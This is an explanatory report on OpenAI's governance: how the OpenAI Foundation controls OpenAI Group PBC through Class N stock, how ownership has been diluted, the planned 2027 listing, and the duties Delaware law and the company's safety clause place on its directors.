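# OpenAI's nonprofit control and its planned public listing

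## OpenAI's structure and its plans to sell shares to the public

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) appoints, and can replace at any time, all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC (the company), the for-profit business that builds and sells the AI models. Both state that their mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

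OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public since late 2025. It sent draft papers to the US securities regulator in June 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, and by early December the company was aiming for 2027. As far as is known, it has not published the drafts. Everything published so far about the Foundation's control therefore describes a private company, and any account of how that control would work after a listing is partly inference.

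### From charity to public benefit corporation

The founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, set up a research laboratory with no products or revenue to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google added computing credits and discounts. This support was enough while the founders thought progress depended mainly on the ideas of top researchers, but not once they concluded that the most advanced models would keep needing more computing power.

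By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. A charity has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and the charity kept control of it. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary, it said returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that went to the charity. The subsidiary negotiated each investor's cap in advance.

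The 2019 paperwork also had a rule for decisions in which investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Only board members with no financial stake in the subsidiary could vote on them, including on payouts to investors and employees, and only a minority of the board could hold a stake at any one time. So OpenAI had already recognized the problem that a stock market listing now raises, though far less money was involved then. The subsidiary's first round brought in a little over $100 million, and Microsoft then added $1 billion.

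Five years later, $10 billion looked far too low. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors providing as much capital as it now needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document commits it to a stated public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, created the form in 2013. The online education platform Coursera uses it, as does Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The form does not itself put a charity in charge, and a PBC's shareholders normally elect its directors, as in a conventional company.

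That is why the December 2024 plan alarmed people. Under it, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity would receive shares, hire its own staff and pursue projects in health care, education and science. This division of labour strongly implied that the charity would give up control, though OpenAI did not say so explicitly. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, later described the proposal as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate nonprofit.

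On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed its plans and announced that the charity would keep control of the business and also become a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief law officers. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reported other pressure on the company: former employees and other charities had petitioned both attorneys general to block the restructuring, and a federal judge had just allowed part of a lawsuit by Musk to go to trial. It is unclear how much each of these influenced the decision. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but thought the revised plan was more than good enough for raising it.

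The reversal was only partial, because OpenAI still removed the cap on investors' returns. Altman argued that the cap had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but made little sense in a world with many. Its removal gave investors the ordinary shares they had asked for in 2024. The charity kept its right to choose the directors, as critics had wanted.

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. This followed nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general, who attached conditions. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints and replaces the company's directors through special voting rights that only it holds. Those rights come with a separate class of shares called Class N stock.

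The two boards have largely the same members. At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. The eighth, computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

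The overlap matters because directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for those they serve. A charity's director owes that duty to the charity and its purpose. A director of an ordinary business corporation owes it to the corporation and its shareholders, and a PBC director must also do the balancing described above. Someone who sits on both of OpenAI's boards owes both sets of duties at once. The conflict between them will become noticeable only when the mission and the share price favor different decisions.

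The recapitalization also removed two practical obstacles to a listing. Under the old arrangement, investors held rights to a limited share of profits, on terms that could differ between investors, and it is hard to see how anyone could trade such rights on an exchange. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that Microsoft, the venture capital firms, the employees and the Foundation now all hold regular equity with no cap on returns. The second obstacle was OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft, which had restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Fortune reported that the two companies' new agreement lifted this restriction.

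### Who owns the company

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. That implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

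These percentages are out of date. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, existing holders own a smaller fraction of the total, an effect known as dilution. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round. Amazon committed $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Lines Up 2026 IPO After $122 Billion Raise*. The round valued the company at $852 billion, including the new money, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*.

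OpenAI's page on its structure still gives only the ownership split at closing, so the later split has to be calculated. If the whole $122 billion bought new shares, those shares make up 122/852 of the company, or about 14%. Every other owner's stake shrinks by the same proportion, which takes the Foundation from 26% to a little over 22%.

| Holder | At closing, 28 October 2025 | Estimate after the March 2026 round |
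|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 22% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about 23% |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | about 40% |
| Buyers of new shares in March 2026 | none | about 14% |

The estimate could be too high or too low. The $122 billion was committed capital, and if some of it has not arrived, OpenAI may not yet have issued all the shares. OpenAI has also presumably kept granting shares to employees, which would dilute the Foundation further. The calculation assumes that Microsoft bought nothing in March. These factors are unlikely to change the Foundation's figure by more than a few percentage points.

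A further round was still open in early December. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and the company cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which summarized reporting by the *Financial Times*. About $11 billion of that had come in by early November. Even if investors buy the full $20 billion, the new shares would be only about 1.6% of the company, and the Foundation would still hold close to 22%. A public offering would dilute the Foundation's stake again. For example, if the company sold new shares equal to 5% of all shares after the offering, the Foundation would hold near 21%.

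The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes with its Class N stock, so a fall in its ordinary stake, however large, does not by itself weaken its control of the board. The Foundation owns less than a quarter of the company, and by this estimate slightly less than Microsoft does, but it still appoints the whole board.

### The listing plan

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and from then on anyone can trade them on an exchange. An American company must first register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, by filing Form S-1, which describes its business, its finances, who controls it and the risks it faces. The company can submit a draft confidentially and receive private comments from SEC staff, but it must publish the document before it starts pitching the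 shares to investors. A confidential filing commits the company to very little, since it can still delay the IPO or abandon it.

At the end of October 2025, just after the recapitalization closed, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion. The company could file in the second half of 2026, according to the report.

*The Wall Street Journal* gave a firmer date on 29 January 2026, when it reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI was "laying the groundwork" for a listing in the fourth quarter of the year. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*, the company had opened informal talks with banks and hired a chief accounting officer, Ajmere Dale, and a finance executive, Cynthia Gaylor, to handle investor relations. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*,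 noted that the *Journal* had suggested OpenAI wanted to list before Anthropic. OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2030. Nolan also pointed out that a listed OpenAI would have to disclose much more about its finances, and perhaps about the risks of its products, and that its shareholders would expect results every quarter.

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had made no final decision on timing. OpenAI was the last of three big AI companies to take this step, according to *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (Scripps News, 2026).

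The fourth-quarter date changed within the month. Altman told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year", which meant by the middle of 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). By 29 June, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) relayed reports that the company might wait until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

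Altman publicly ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview that *Fortune* released on 12 September. The timing was not much of a surprise, but his explanation was newer. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said, citing the work that safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend) would require. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quoted him as happy to do that work "as a private company". People dispute whether safety or price did more to delay the listing, and the public record does not settle it.

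With the IPO postponed, OpenAI went back to private investors. News of the new round came at the end of September, less than three weeks after the interview, according to *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026). On 4 November the company's president, Greg Brockman, told a technology conference in California that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Anthropic listed first, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

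On 1 December the *Financial Times*, citing six people familiar with the funding talks, put OpenAI's listing in the first half of 2027. In a 3 December memo to employees, which Bloomberg obtained, Brockman wrote, "We're going to become a public company," and told them to judge projects by the revenue they would bring in soon. In *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) described the memo as preparation for a listing in 2027. In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, published on 4 December, Forlini (2026) wrote only that the company planned to go public "sometime in 2027".

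The year is well supported, because Brockman has stated it publicly and Friar has told the whole staff. A listing in the first half of the year is less certain, because that timing comes from unnamed sources and the plan has already slipped once. The company can probably afford another delay. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it expects to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026. At that rate the money would last almost three years, though OpenAI has very large data center bills ahead.

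A postponed listing leaves the Foundation's position as it was in October 2025. It appoints the board of a company owned mostly by large investors and employees, who bought or earned their shares knowing that a charity was in charge. Once the shares trade on an exchange, pension funds, index funds and individuals will own them too, and investors' reactions to the board's decisions will affect the share price daily. If the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, stopped one that analysts had counted on for the next quarter's revenue, the price could fall, and some shareholders might want the decision reversed or the directors removed.

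What happens next depends on whether the Foundation still has its control after the listing. When companies go public, they commonly rewrite their certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out each class of shares and its votes. Nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers knows what a rewritten certificate would contain. If the Foundation keeps its powers, the outcome also depends on whether it would use them when the mission costs the Foundation and other shareholders money.

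## Who would control a listed OpenAI

Under the current terms, the Foundation would control a listed OpenAI. Its Class N stock would give it the same powers as it has now, however many ordinary shares the public bought. These terms are in the company's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025, and in OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general. The company can rewrite the certificate before a listing, but most changes that would weaken the Foundation need its written approval.

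Control here means the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and to veto certain major changes. The Foundation does not run the business. It cannot set prices or tell a director how to vote, though it can replace a director whose votes it dislikes. Its Safety and Security Committee can also block a model's release, under a separate contract with the company. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, called this arrangement a significant downgrade from the previous structure, in which the charity had management-level control of the business.

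### Appointing and removing directors

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before the recapitalization closed. Under its second paragraph, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

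*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a Harvard study of OpenAI's legal documents, found that the certificate gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one share of Class N stock. A bare majority can fill every board seat because it normally wins the vote for each one.

There may be only one Class N share. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. That total would fit one Class N share plus 17.87 billion ordinary ones, but this is a guess from the number.

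The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. They also choose the company's directors, who are for now mostly the same people. Shareholders therefore have no vote that can decide who sits on either board.

The Foundation can also end this arrangement by relinquishing its Class N stock. The California memorandum leaves the Foundation's board to decide when, "if ever", to do so, and does not set out when it would be justified. Neither the company nor its shareholders can force the decision. The main limit on the board is its legal duty to the mission. Anyone who wanted to end the charity's control would first have to persuade the Foundation's directors.

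### What the Foundation can veto

The memorandum's seventh paragraph lists six things the company cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval. These approval rights also last only while the Foundation holds Class N stock.

The company needs the Foundation's agreement to amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, which set rules for how the board works, or any part of Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission. Fried and Reiter quote the safety clause, which makes directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, from the same article. So the company cannot delete or soften that clause unless the Foundation agrees.

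The Foundation must also approve any "Deemed Liquidation Event" and any sale of material assets. The first term comes from venture capital contracts and usually covers a merger that leaves the old shareholders with less than half the votes, or a sale of nearly all of a company's assets, but the certificate's own definition governs. The memorandum gives no figure for "material", so the Foundation and the company could disagree about whether the sale of a product line needs approval.

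Two further rights protect the Foundation's majority in director elections. The company cannot issue more Class N stock without approval, which prevents it from giving someone else the same powers on its own. It also needs approval to issue or create other shares that vote on directors, except that it may issue Class B common stock to pay for acquisitions and may authorize additional Class B stock.

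These exceptions would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote on directors. Class B holders probably do have a vote, but the Class N majority always outvotes them. Authorizing shares only makes them available to issue. Read literally, the memorandum lets the company authorize more Class B shares without the Foundation's consent, but not issue new ones to the public for cash. On that reading, the Foundation could veto the public offering. The company could avoid the veto by selling shares with no vote on directors, or by listing existing shares without issuing new ones. Either way, public shareholders' votes could not decide an election of directors.

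The last right is a catch-all that requires the company to get approval for any change to its certificate or bylaws that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of the Class N holder. This includes changes made through a merger, which can replace a company's whole certificate.

The word "disproportionately" is open to some interpretation. Suppose the company wanted to let other shareholders remove directors by a simple majority instead of two thirds. The Foundation's appointees would be easier to dismiss, but the stated rights of the Class N stock would not change, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the Foundation had to approve. In practice the Foundation would have another way to block the change, because Delaware law normally requires the board to propose a change to the certificate before shareholders can vote on it, and the Foundation appoints the board.

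### The shareholders' power to remove directors

Other shareholders' one direct power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to Fried and Reiter, that third is calculated from all the seats, including vacant ones. The company's board had seven members when the recapitalization closed. David Vélez and Robin Vince have since joined both the company's and the nonprofit's boards, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If nobody has left, the company's board has nine seats, and shareholders could remove three directors a year.

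How hard such a vote would be to win depends on whether the Foundation's own ordinary shares count. The two published accounts of the rule disagree on this, although both cite the same article of the certificate. Not For Private Gain describes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders, and adds in a note that the Foundation's 26% of the shares would make it harder to remove a director it supported. Fried and Reiter describe a vote of two thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not hold.

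If the Foundation's shares count and it votes against removal, two thirds of all votes must come from the other shareholders. With a Foundation stake of *f*, the fraction of their votes needed is (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*). At a 26% stake, that is 0.667 ÷ 0.74, or about 90%. If the Foundation's shares do not count, removal always needs two thirds of the other shareholders' votes.

| Foundation's ordinary stake | Other shareholders who must agree, if the Foundation's shares count | Other shareholders who must agree, if they do not count |
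|---|---|---|
| 26% (at closing) | about 90% | about 67% |
| 22% (estimate after the March 2026 round) | about 85% | about 67% |
| 20% | about 83% | about 67% |
| 0% | about 67% | about 67% |

Fried and Reiter are probably right, because they state the exclusion expressly as part of the rule, while Not For Private Gain makes its point in passing. If so, the Foundation's ordinary shares do not protect its directors from removal, and diluting those shares does not make removal easier. If Not For Private Gain is right, every funding round makes removal a little easier. The company would have to describe the rule in its public Form S-1, which should settle the question.

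Even the lower threshold would be hard to reach, partly because of Microsoft. On estimates for March 2026, the Foundation holds about 22% of the shares, Microsoft about 23% and everyone else about 55%. If each ordinary share carries one vote, which fits OpenAI's statement that all equity holders own the same type of stock, the campaign would need two thirds of the shares outside the Foundation, or 52% of the total. Without Microsoft, it would need about 95% of the shares held by everyone else. If the Foundation's shares also count, the campaign would need 67% of the total, which it could not reach without Microsoft.

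A listing might make the vote even harder to win. Fried and Reiter describe the threshold as a share of voting power, which suggests that not voting has the same effect as voting no. Many individual investors never vote. If the owners of a fifth of the non-Foundation shares did not vote, a campaign would need about 83% of the votes cast.

### A sale, a takeover bid and a shareholder revolt

Suppose first that the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares. It would lose its claim on the company's future profits, apart from its warrant, but it would keep its Class N stock. It could still appoint every director, remove any of them and veto the same six kinds of change. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warned investors that the Foundation can sell its stake at any time and still control the board. Both belong to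 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that pressed California to intervene in the restructuring.

If the Foundation sold all its shares but kept control, it would lose nothing when the share price fell, which could reasonably worry investors. But it would also have less reason to let the share price influence a safety decision. The Foundation is unlikely to sell its whole stake soon because the stake is so large, but a partial sale is quite plausible because it needs cash for its grants.

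A takeover bid at, say, twice the market price would test the arrangement harder. If the bidder proposed a merger, the company's board would have to agree, and the Foundation could almost certainly veto the deal as a Deemed Liquidation Event. The bidder could instead offer to buy shares directly from their owners, without the board's agreement. That might not count as a transaction by the company, in which case the veto would not apply.

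Buying the shares would still not give the bidder control. If every shareholder except the Foundation accepted the offer, the bidder would own about 78% of the company and could pass the removal vote alone on either reading of the rule. It could then dismiss three of the nine directors each year, but the Foundation would appoint their replacements. The bidder would have paid around twice the market value of those shares and would not have chosen any directors.

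A sensible bidder would pay that price only if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, so the decision would rest with the Foundation's board. Accepting would double the value of a stake that Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The directors could accept, arguing that so much money would serve the mission better than control of the company does, or they could refuse. OpenAI's shareholders could not vote out a board that turned down the money, as shareholders at most listed companies could.

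This resistance to takeovers may have been part of the original appeal. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity, possibly to defend against an unsolicited bid. Musk was trying to buy the business at the time. The campaign also suggests that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power would mainly strengthen their own position against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

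The third case is a long campaign by shareholders against directors who put safety first. The shareholders vote out three of the nine directors, and the Foundation appoints three people with similar views, perhaps the same day. The shareholders remove three more of the original directors a year later and the last three a year after that. All nine are then gone, but the Foundation has chosen every replacement. It might even be able to reappoint directors whom shareholders have just removed, since neither published account mentions a ban on doing so.

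Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power has "little bite", since the Foundation can refill the seats at once and shareholders know it. They are right about the law. Not For Private Gain argues that any power to fire directors weakens the charity's control, which is also fair, because a removal vote can weaken that control without changing who appoints the board. Good candidates may decline a seat likely to bring a public fight, and the Foundation may start to pick people whom investors will tolerate. A two-thirds vote is so hard to win that a failed attempt with 50% or 60% support is the more realistic threat, and it would still embarrass the board.

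Shareholders may have more effective ways to influence the board than voting. In November 2023 the charity's board had full legal control of the business, and investors had no right to remove anyone. Fried and Reiter recount that after the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and 700 of about 770 employees said they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The board gave in after five days, and all but one of the remaining directors stepped down. The Class N stock would not prevent investors and employees from forcing the board to back down again.

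### What could change at the IPO

Many of the changes companies make to their certificates at an IPO are routine. Private investors often hold preferred shares, which carry special protections and normally convert into ordinary shares at the IPO so that the public can buy one simple kind of stock. OpenAI's certificate authorizes about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to Donovan. A restatement would probably remove most of the terms that apply to those shares.

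The Foundation's powers are a different matter, because the existing certificate protects them against exactly this kind of rewriting. The consent needed depends on the term:

| Term | Whose consent a change would need |
|---|---|
| The mission and the safety clause | The company's board, its shareholders and the Foundation |
| The Class N right to appoint directors | The company's board, its shareholders and the Foundation |
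| New shares that vote on directors | The Foundation, except for the two Class B exceptions |
| The two-thirds removal vote and its yearly limit | The company's board and shareholders; the Foundation too, if the change would hurt the Class N stock disproportionately |
| The terms of the preferred shares | The company's board and shareholders, and usually the preferred holders |
| The Safety and Security Committee's approval right | The company and the Foundation, as parties to the contract |

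The requirement for board and shareholder consent comes from Delaware's general corporate law, and the rest comes mostly from the California memorandum. OpenAI must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the mission or a material cut in its Class N rights.

The committee's approval right is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published the contract that sets it out. The California memorandum required the company and the Foundation to put the right in a contract, so restating the certificate would not by itself affect it. But contracts that give private investors special rights often end automatically when a company goes public. If this one does, the committee could lose its contractual right on the first day of trading without a vote. It would be strange for the attorneys general to have accepted such a clause, since California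 was to receive a copy of the contract promptly, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

OpenAI executive Chris Lehane has told *WIRED* that the structure will stay, and abandoning it would mean reopening the settlement with the attorneys general. His statement is useful evidence of the company's intentions but does not bind it, and some of the structure's terms could change even if the structure stays. In its September update, Not For Private Gain asked that OpenAI's first annual report on its mission confirm that the Foundation would keep its Class N powers, and the committee its contractual rights, after an IPO.

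If the terms change, it will probably be because the Foundation agreed to a smaller concession. Founders' special shares often expire after a set number of years, or when the founder's stake falls below some minimum. Investors who dislike having a controller with no money at stake could ask for a similar rule for Class N stock. The banks selling the shares might support them if they thought the rule would raise the price. Nobody is known to have publicly proposed this for OpenAI. With the listing postponed, the Foundation is also under little time pressure to make concessions.

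### Founders' shares and controlled companies

Investors are used to buying shares in companies they cannot control. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with a small minority of the stock, because he holds shares with ten votes each. Class N stock has a similar effect on director elections but differs in ways that matter to a buyer.

A founder's control usually depends on owning a fair amount of the company. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of all shares to hold a majority of the votes. Control through Class N stock doesn't require a minimum stake.

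A founder with most of the votes can approve a merger or pass a shareholder resolution alone. The Foundation's guaranteed majority, as Fried and Reiter describe it, applies to the election of directors. On other questions, the Foundation appears to have only the votes of its ordinary shares, plus its vetoes. It can block a merger that every other shareholder wants, but it could not approve one that they all opposed.

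The biggest difference between a controlling founder and the Foundation is how each may use its power. A founder can generally vote out of self-interest, and usually gains when other shareholders gain. As a charity, the Foundation must use its votes for the mission, even when that costs shareholders money. According to Aguilar and Bracy, no charity of its kind has previously taken public a company it controls. If that is right, investors have no close precedent to help them price the risk.

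The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both have special rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. A listed OpenAI would very probably qualify because a single Class N share carries a majority of those votes, even with other shareholders owning about 78% of the company's stock.

A controlled company may opt out of some of the exchange's governance rules. It does not need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors without significant ties to the company. It also does not need fully independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. It must still have an independent audit committee and tell investors which exemptions it uses.

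OpenAI has already given up much of the freedom that controlled-company status would give it. Under the California memorandum, most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, compensation and nominating committees. These promises do not depend on the exchange's rules, so that status would not release OpenAI from them.

The status could still affect who counts as independent. The memorandum bars employees and managers from counting as independent, but otherwise lets the company's board decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. The exchanges add fixed tests, including limits on payments between the listed company and a director's employer. If OpenAI used the exemption, it could apply its own looser standard to most of the board and to the pay and nominating committees. Otherwise, the exchange's tests would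 also apply to them. OpenAI would have to disclose its choice in the public Form S-1.

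## What directors owe to the mission and to shareholders

The Foundation picks the company's directors, but Delaware law and the company's certificate determine whom they must serve. On most decisions, directors must balance the mission against other interests, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security, and some very profitable decisions are hard to classify.

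### Three versions of the duty

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. They can spend money on safety testing, higher wages or gifts to charity as long as they can plausibly argue that shareholders gain in the long run, and courts seldom question such arguments. Directors face legal trouble mainly when they admit that shareholders' returns are not the aim. In 2010, for example, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had justified as a way to preserve the classified-advertising site's public-service culture.

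Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It does not rank these interests or give a formula for balancing them, so when mission and commercial success conflict, it leaves the choice to the directors. OpenAI's website is therefore too optimistic when it describes the form as ensuring that "mission and commercial success advance together".

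OpenAI Group's certificate adds the safety clause, which requires directors to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", according to OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). On these issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". That also rules out the interests of employees, customers and business partners, so a director could not vote to keep a dangerous product on sale to save jobs.

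| | Ordinary Delaware company | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Group, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors weigh | Shareholders' interests | Shareholders' interests, those of other people affected, and the public benefit | The mission only |
| Can they knowingly leave shareholders worse off? | Generally no | Yes, if the other interests justify it | Yes, and they may not count the loss |
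| Can they put profit first? | Yes | Often | No |
| Where the rule comes from | Mostly court decisions | Section 365 | The company's certificate |

The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not change any of this. Not For Private Gain (2025) made this point to the two attorneys general in May of that year, before the safety clause existed. A director elected by the Foundation has the same duty to balance as one elected by investors. The Foundation can dismiss a director who puts profit first, but the replacement faces the same circumstances and might feel bound to decide the same way. The group therefore wanted the certificate to put the mission first. OpenAI's previous for-profit subsidiary had such a rule for every decision. Under its operating agreement, the duty to the mission "take[s] precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The safety clause keeps that priority for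 one category of decisions.

The letter probably overstated how much the balancing requirement would constrain a director who favors the mission. Section 365 gives directors so much discretion that a court would hardly ever force them to choose either profit or the mission. The group was mainly worried about the lack of enforcement for the mission.

### How much room directors have

Section 365(b) protects a director's balancing decision if the director is informed, has no personal stake in the outcome, and does not decide in a way that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet.

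Suppose advertisements in ChatGPT would earn $5 billion a year. The board might reject them because it thinks they would make the chatbot's answers less trustworthy, even though shareholders would lose a lot of money. Or it might accept them because the company needs the money. A sensible person could approve of either decision, and a court would very likely uphold either. The court might step in if the directors had never looked at the figures, or if one of them owned an advertising firm that stood to win the business.

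Under section 365(c), owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. This would matter more if a listed OpenAI paid its directors partly in shares, as many public companies do. Most large Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the law does not let them do so for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the same subsection, striking a poor balance does not count as either unless the director has a conflict or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, so a director who did so would usually pay no damages.

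Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, writes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, and expects public benefit corporations to keep favoring shareholders while benefiting from the form's good reputation. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns shares in the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that boards can cite competing aims to shield their decisions from scrutiny. Both are right that the law gives boards wide discretion, but that discretion also protects a board that gives up profit for the public's sake. Much therefore depends on who chooses the board, which at OpenAI is the Foundation.

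Members of the public cannot enforce the balance. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the company's public benefit. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, nonetheless says that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty that broad could bind anyone, and it would probably carry little weight in a lawsuit against the company's directors. Not For Private Gain makes a related point about the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. That promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, and it is not.

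The California memorandum blurs the difference between the two boards' duties. Directors who sit on both must take annual training, which is supposed to teach them that they owe their duties "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is accurate for the Foundation's board, but for the company's board it is accurate only on safety and security. On everything else, section 365(a) requires the company's directors to take shareholders' interests into account.

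### Why Delaware law permits the clause

The clause relies on section 141(a), which makes the board responsible for managing a company except where the law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. If the certificate does so, the board's powers and duties "shall be exercised or performed to such extent" as it provides, according to the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. According to legal commentary on FindLaw, the section allows a certificate to alter the board's power to manage. A company might use such an exception to give some decisions to a particular shareholder. OpenAI's more unusual exception limits the reasons for which its board may act.

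Both attorneys general described the clause as consistent with section 141(a), but no court appears to have ruled on it. An investor could argue that the clause conflicts with section 365(a), which requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, because a board cannot balance interests it may not consider. The investor could also argue that section 141(a) cannot excuse OpenAI's board from this duty, because under section 361 the rules for public benefit corporations prevail where they differ from the rest of the corporation law.

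OpenAI would have two good replies. First, Section 141(a) applies to duties that "this chapter" imposes, and the balancing duty is in the same chapter, so the certificate can set how far the board must perform it. Second, Section 365(a) concerns how the board manages the business as a whole. A company that puts the mission first on safety and weighs profit elsewhere is striking a balance, though not within each decision. These replies are probably enough, and a challenger who bought shares when the clause was already in the certificate would have a weaker case. But the question is still open, and a listing would give many more people a reason to take it to court.

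### What "only the mission" rules out

The clause restricts the reasons directors can act on, but does not require them to pick the safest option. If they believe that releasing a model early would do more good than harm for humanity, they can release it early. They can consider revenue if they treat it as a means to the mission. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it needs enormous sums to build AGI. Without considering shareholders' returns, a director could reason that a delay would leave OpenAI with less money, causing it to fall behind and have less influence over whether AGI benefits everyone.

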